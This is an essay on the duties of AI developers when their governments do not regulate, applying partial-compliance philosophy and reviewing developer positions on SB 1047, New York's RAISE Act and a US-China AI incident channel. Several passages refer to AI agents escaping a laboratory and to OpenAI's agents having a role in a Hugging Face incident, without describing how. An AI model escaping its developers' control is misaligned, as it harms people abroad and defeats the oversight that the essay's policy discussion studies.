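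For Valentini, a company acquires duties like a state's when it enjoys privileges like a state's in practice, and power alone is not enough. Valentini's example is Bill Gates, who could perhaps provide a poor village with food, shelter and sanitation. Few people would call him a human rights violator for not doing so, though they might well say it of the village's own government. The government claims a right to rule the villagers and to keep outsiders from interfering, and it can justify these privileges only by looking after the villagers. An AI developer has such privileges only to a small extent. Nobody has to obey OpenAI, but it does decide how much danger strangers face from its tests.

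Williams (2018), in *Ranking Agents of Justice*, gives another reason to expect more of developers than of other rich companies. When people are trapped in a burning building, we look first to a trained firefighter, and then perhaps to the strongest bystander. If one bystander started the fire, we would want her to help first. But if she uses a wheelchair, she probably cannot carry anyone out, so we also have to consider who is able to help. Williams concludes that capacity matters, but that a company's part in causing the problem is a stronger reason to make it act. A developer creates the danger and can do more than anyone else to contain it, neither of which is true of an equally rich bank.

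### Taking up the slack

Suppose a developer does its part and its government does not. Philosophers have studied this problem through a case adapted from Peter Singer, which Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss in *Partial Compliance Theory*. Ten children are drowning in a pond, and ten adults are on the shore, each able to save all ten children. Each adult ought to save one child, but nine walk away. Must the remaining adult save one child or all ten?

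Liam Murphy thinks the duty to rescue belongs to the group, and that each person owes only a fair share of it. Other people's wrongdoing does not increase that share. David Miller also resists making people do more than their share, but for a different reason. In his view, people who shirk are moral agents, unlike a fallen tree that blocks a rescuer's way to the pond, so the responsibility for what they leave undone stays with them. *Taking up the slack?* (Miller, 2013) describes real cases of shirking, such as countries that share out a fishing quota, some of which then ignore it.

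Kugelberg and Stemplowska reply to Miller that we do not normally refuse to help victims just because a wrongdoer caused their situation. They also point out, against Murphy, that the group's duty could be divided again whenever someone leaves. If five adults leave, the other five would each have to save two children. Murphy has to fix the shares at one moment, but if the adults reach the pond at different times, any choice of moment is arbitrary.

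Others accept that doing more than one's share is unfair but deny that this removes the duty. Finley (2023) argues in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* that people who shirk wrong both those they fail to rescue and those who have to do the extra work. He notes Anja Karnein's view that the unfairness does not weaken the duty to help but may affect what the shirkers owe in compensation. *Stepping in for the Polluters?* grants that stepping in for others on climate change is unfair but denies that this is a decisive objection.

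Finley's main real example is migrant rescue in the Mediterranean. In 2013 a boat carrying about 500 migrants from Libya sank near the Italian island of Lampedusa, killing more than 300. Italy began a naval rescue programme, which reportedly saved about 200,000 people in its one year, and appealed to the rest of the European Union to share the cost. The EU's border agency then replaced the programme with an operation that critics say concentrated on border control. Thousands of people have died or gone missing since. Italy had good reason to complain about its partners, but rescuing the people in the water was no less urgent. The example also shows the risk that a new public body will take over a task and then do a different one.

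Finley argues that people who shirk are partly responsible for the burden on those who act, even when help from any one shirker would have made no difference. In Finley's example, three swimmers see six drowning children. Each swimmer can save two easily and three at most. One saves three, while Smith and Jones save none. Jones says that if he alone had helped her, she would still have had to save three, so he added nothing to her burden. Smith can say the same. Finley compares them to people who vote for a winning candidate, each of whom helps to elect him even if no single vote decides the result. Similarly, a government that sets up no AI inspectorate can't excuse itself by saying that several others have set up none either.

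L. Jonathan Cohen feared that if conscientious people always step in, everyone else will be tempted to do nothing. Finley replies that people still have a duty to act even if they predict that others will help, but he concedes that he has no answer if Cohen's point is only about psychology. The psychological point is important for AI because legislators who see developers hiring respected auditors may decide that they need not pay for an agency.

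### What a developer owes when its government will not regulate

A developer in this position might have a duty to restrain its own work, oversee other developers, or help create a competent public body. The argument about slack applies differently to each of these duties.

Kugelberg and Stemplowska note that Murphy's fair shares concern duties to help people, whereas each of us individually has a duty not to harm others. Restraint falls under the duty not to harm, so a developer that exercises it is not taking up slack left by others. A developer that runs a dangerous test without adequate safeguards is more like someone who pushes children into the pond than like an adult who declines to save a tenth child. Even on Murphy's view, then, it cannot justify the test by saying that the government failed to forbid it.

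The developer could reply that its government considered the danger and decided the benefits were worth it. This would be a serious argument if legislators had known the facts and deliberately accepted the risk. It is much weaker if a bill ran out of time, or if only the developer's staff knew about something like OpenAI's alarm of June 27. An elected legislature may accept some risks on its citizens' behalf, but its failure to pass a law does not show that it has accepted them.

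Oversight of other developers is closer to the pond case. Suppose six companies ought to share the $60 million annual cost of a common team of evaluators, and two refuse. If Murphy is right, the other four still owe only $10 million each, and a third of the work does not get done. If Karnein and Finley are right, the four may have to pay $15 million each. For companies of this size, the extra $5 million is small compared with the harm the evaluators might prevent, so the case for taking up the slack seems stronger here.

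But the main obstacle would probably be a lack of power rather than money. A company that refuses to pay may also refuse to let the evaluators in, and its competitors have no right to enter its laboratories. They should not have the power to stop its tests either, since they would profit from doing so. Developers can still warn one another about dangers, open their own laboratories to inspection and report reckless conduct to the authorities. They cannot have a duty to do the rest of a regulator's job, because they lack the powers it requires.

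The case for helping to create a public body is the strongest of the three after restraint. Doing so is a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than giving up a model, and it addresses Cohen's worry, because a public body would relieve the developer of the extra work. Collins and Lawford-Smith think that citizens whose state neglects a task such as limiting climate change may have to raise awareness or campaign for a new government department. A developer has far more influence over AI policy than an ordinary citizen, so it can reasonably be expected to do more.

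*Stepping in for the Polluters?* argues that even if cutting one's own emissions were ineffective, one could still take up the slack in other ways. Similarly, a developer that thinks pausing alone would be futile can still help create a regulator.

A company that helps to design its own regulator may design a weak one. This is harder if the company gives its evidence in public and leaves legislators to decide the agency's powers, funding and staff. The company may not want to give the most important help, such as explaining which internal records an inspector would need to catch it breaking the rules.

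### What developers have done about regulation

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on September 9, 2026, Reuters reported. The call went further than the voluntary White House accord that OpenAI signed three weeks later. Amodei's essay that month proposed embedded evaluators, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, since the other two steps require others to agree.

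These statements are some evidence that both companies accept a duty to support public oversight. But a company risks little by calling for rules in general, particularly when Congress seems unlikely to pass any soon. Its position on a particular bill is better evidence, because the bill might become law and restrict what the company does.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In 2024 OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should make rules of this kind. Anthropic asked for amendments, including the removal of a proposed state office for frontier models and limits on the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

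Both companies had respectable reasons. Fifty different state laws could be hard to follow, and an inexperienced state office might have written bad rules. But Anthropic's changes removed two things a public overseer would need, an office of its own and the power to act before an accident. OpenAI's preference for federal law would have been more convincing if a federal bill with comparable force had been close to passing.

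The companies may have changed their minds since 2024, and OpenAI's call in September suggests that it has. The best evidence will be their support for a specific bill that lets officials enter a laboratory, see internal records and stop a test, and their continued support if the bill delays one of their own models.

### People at risk in other countries

A government's decision not to regulate is hardest to defend to people abroad. Besides the limit on nuclear liability, Goodin gives examples of international law being stricter about harm to foreigners than about harm to a country's own citizens. A government may allow factory fumes that damage its own citizens' property, but not fumes that do similar damage across the border. It may dam a river entirely within its territory, but not one that flows into another country if the dam would disadvantage people downstream.

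If the same principle applied to AI, the US government could not accept the risk of an escaped agent on behalf of patients in a Toronto hospital. The Canadian government is their protector, and it can strengthen the hospital's defences and complain to Washington, but it cannot inspect the American laboratory. In Goodin's terms, other states share a residual responsibility because the patients' protector is unable to keep them safe from this danger. The United States is the obvious state to act because it has authority over the laboratory. The developer also has a duty of restraint towards the patients, whatever the US government does.

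New York's RAISE Act fills a small part of the gap left by the federal government. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, although WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers would have to register from November.

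New York will therefore have public officials whose job includes watching AI developers, which is more than a voluntary accord provides. Their office will answer to New York's elected government, not to anyone in Toronto. Developers still will not need the office's permission to run a test or release a model. The reporting deadline might also have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI told the public within about two days of detecting its agents' role.

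In September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The next exchange was due by November. The channel could help one government warn the other about an escaped agent, or persuade it that an attack was an accident. That would be valuable between two nuclear powers, but a warning comes after the agent has escaped, and the talks give neither government a right to inspect the other's laboratories. Canada and other countries are not part of the talks, even though an agent from either side could reach their hospitals.
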